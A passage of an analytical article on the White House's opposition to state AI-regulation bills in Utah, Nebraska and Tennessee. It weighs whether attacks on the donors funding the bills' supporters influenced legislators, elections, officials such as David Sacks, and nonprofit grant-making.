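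The administration gave other reasons for opposing the bills. In its one-sentence memo, the White House objected to HB 286 as contrary to the administration's AI agenda and did not mention donors. Senator Michael McKell, who carried the bill in Utah's Senate, told KUER that the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them. When Axios asked about Nebraska and Tennessee, a White House official talked about a national framework for AI.

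Published accounts of the three bills don't quote any legislator who opposed a bill because of who had funded its supporters. This is weak evidence that the funding didn't sway legislators, since they might give that reason only in private. But if criticizing the funding had been persuasive, opponents would have had good reason to do it openly, because it would have given Republicans an easier explanation for dropping a popular bill than pressure from Washington.

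The elections offer little more support for the attacks. Fiefia, who had campaigned against the industry's money, won his primary easily after the Washington Examiner reported Encode's donation. Bores lost, but to a colleague who had supported the same law. Some voters in that race may have disliked AI money from either side. Supporters of regulation in Utah tried to exploit a similar feeling with billboards against Sacks, Axios reported.

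The attacks may have had more effect on decision-makers in Washington. Sacks helped shape the policy that led the White House to oppose state bills, and he publicly described the bills' supporters as part of a scheme paid for by a few billionaires. An official who believed that would have had little reason to negotiate over the Utah bill. But Sacks also believed that state rules would hold back American companies, and that belief alone could explain the memo.

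The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed the subpoenas to OpenAI's critics among the things about the company that had unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders. A foundation that decides not to fund work on a state bill for this reason would probably never announce it, so the attacks' largest effect could be to deter grants without public notice.
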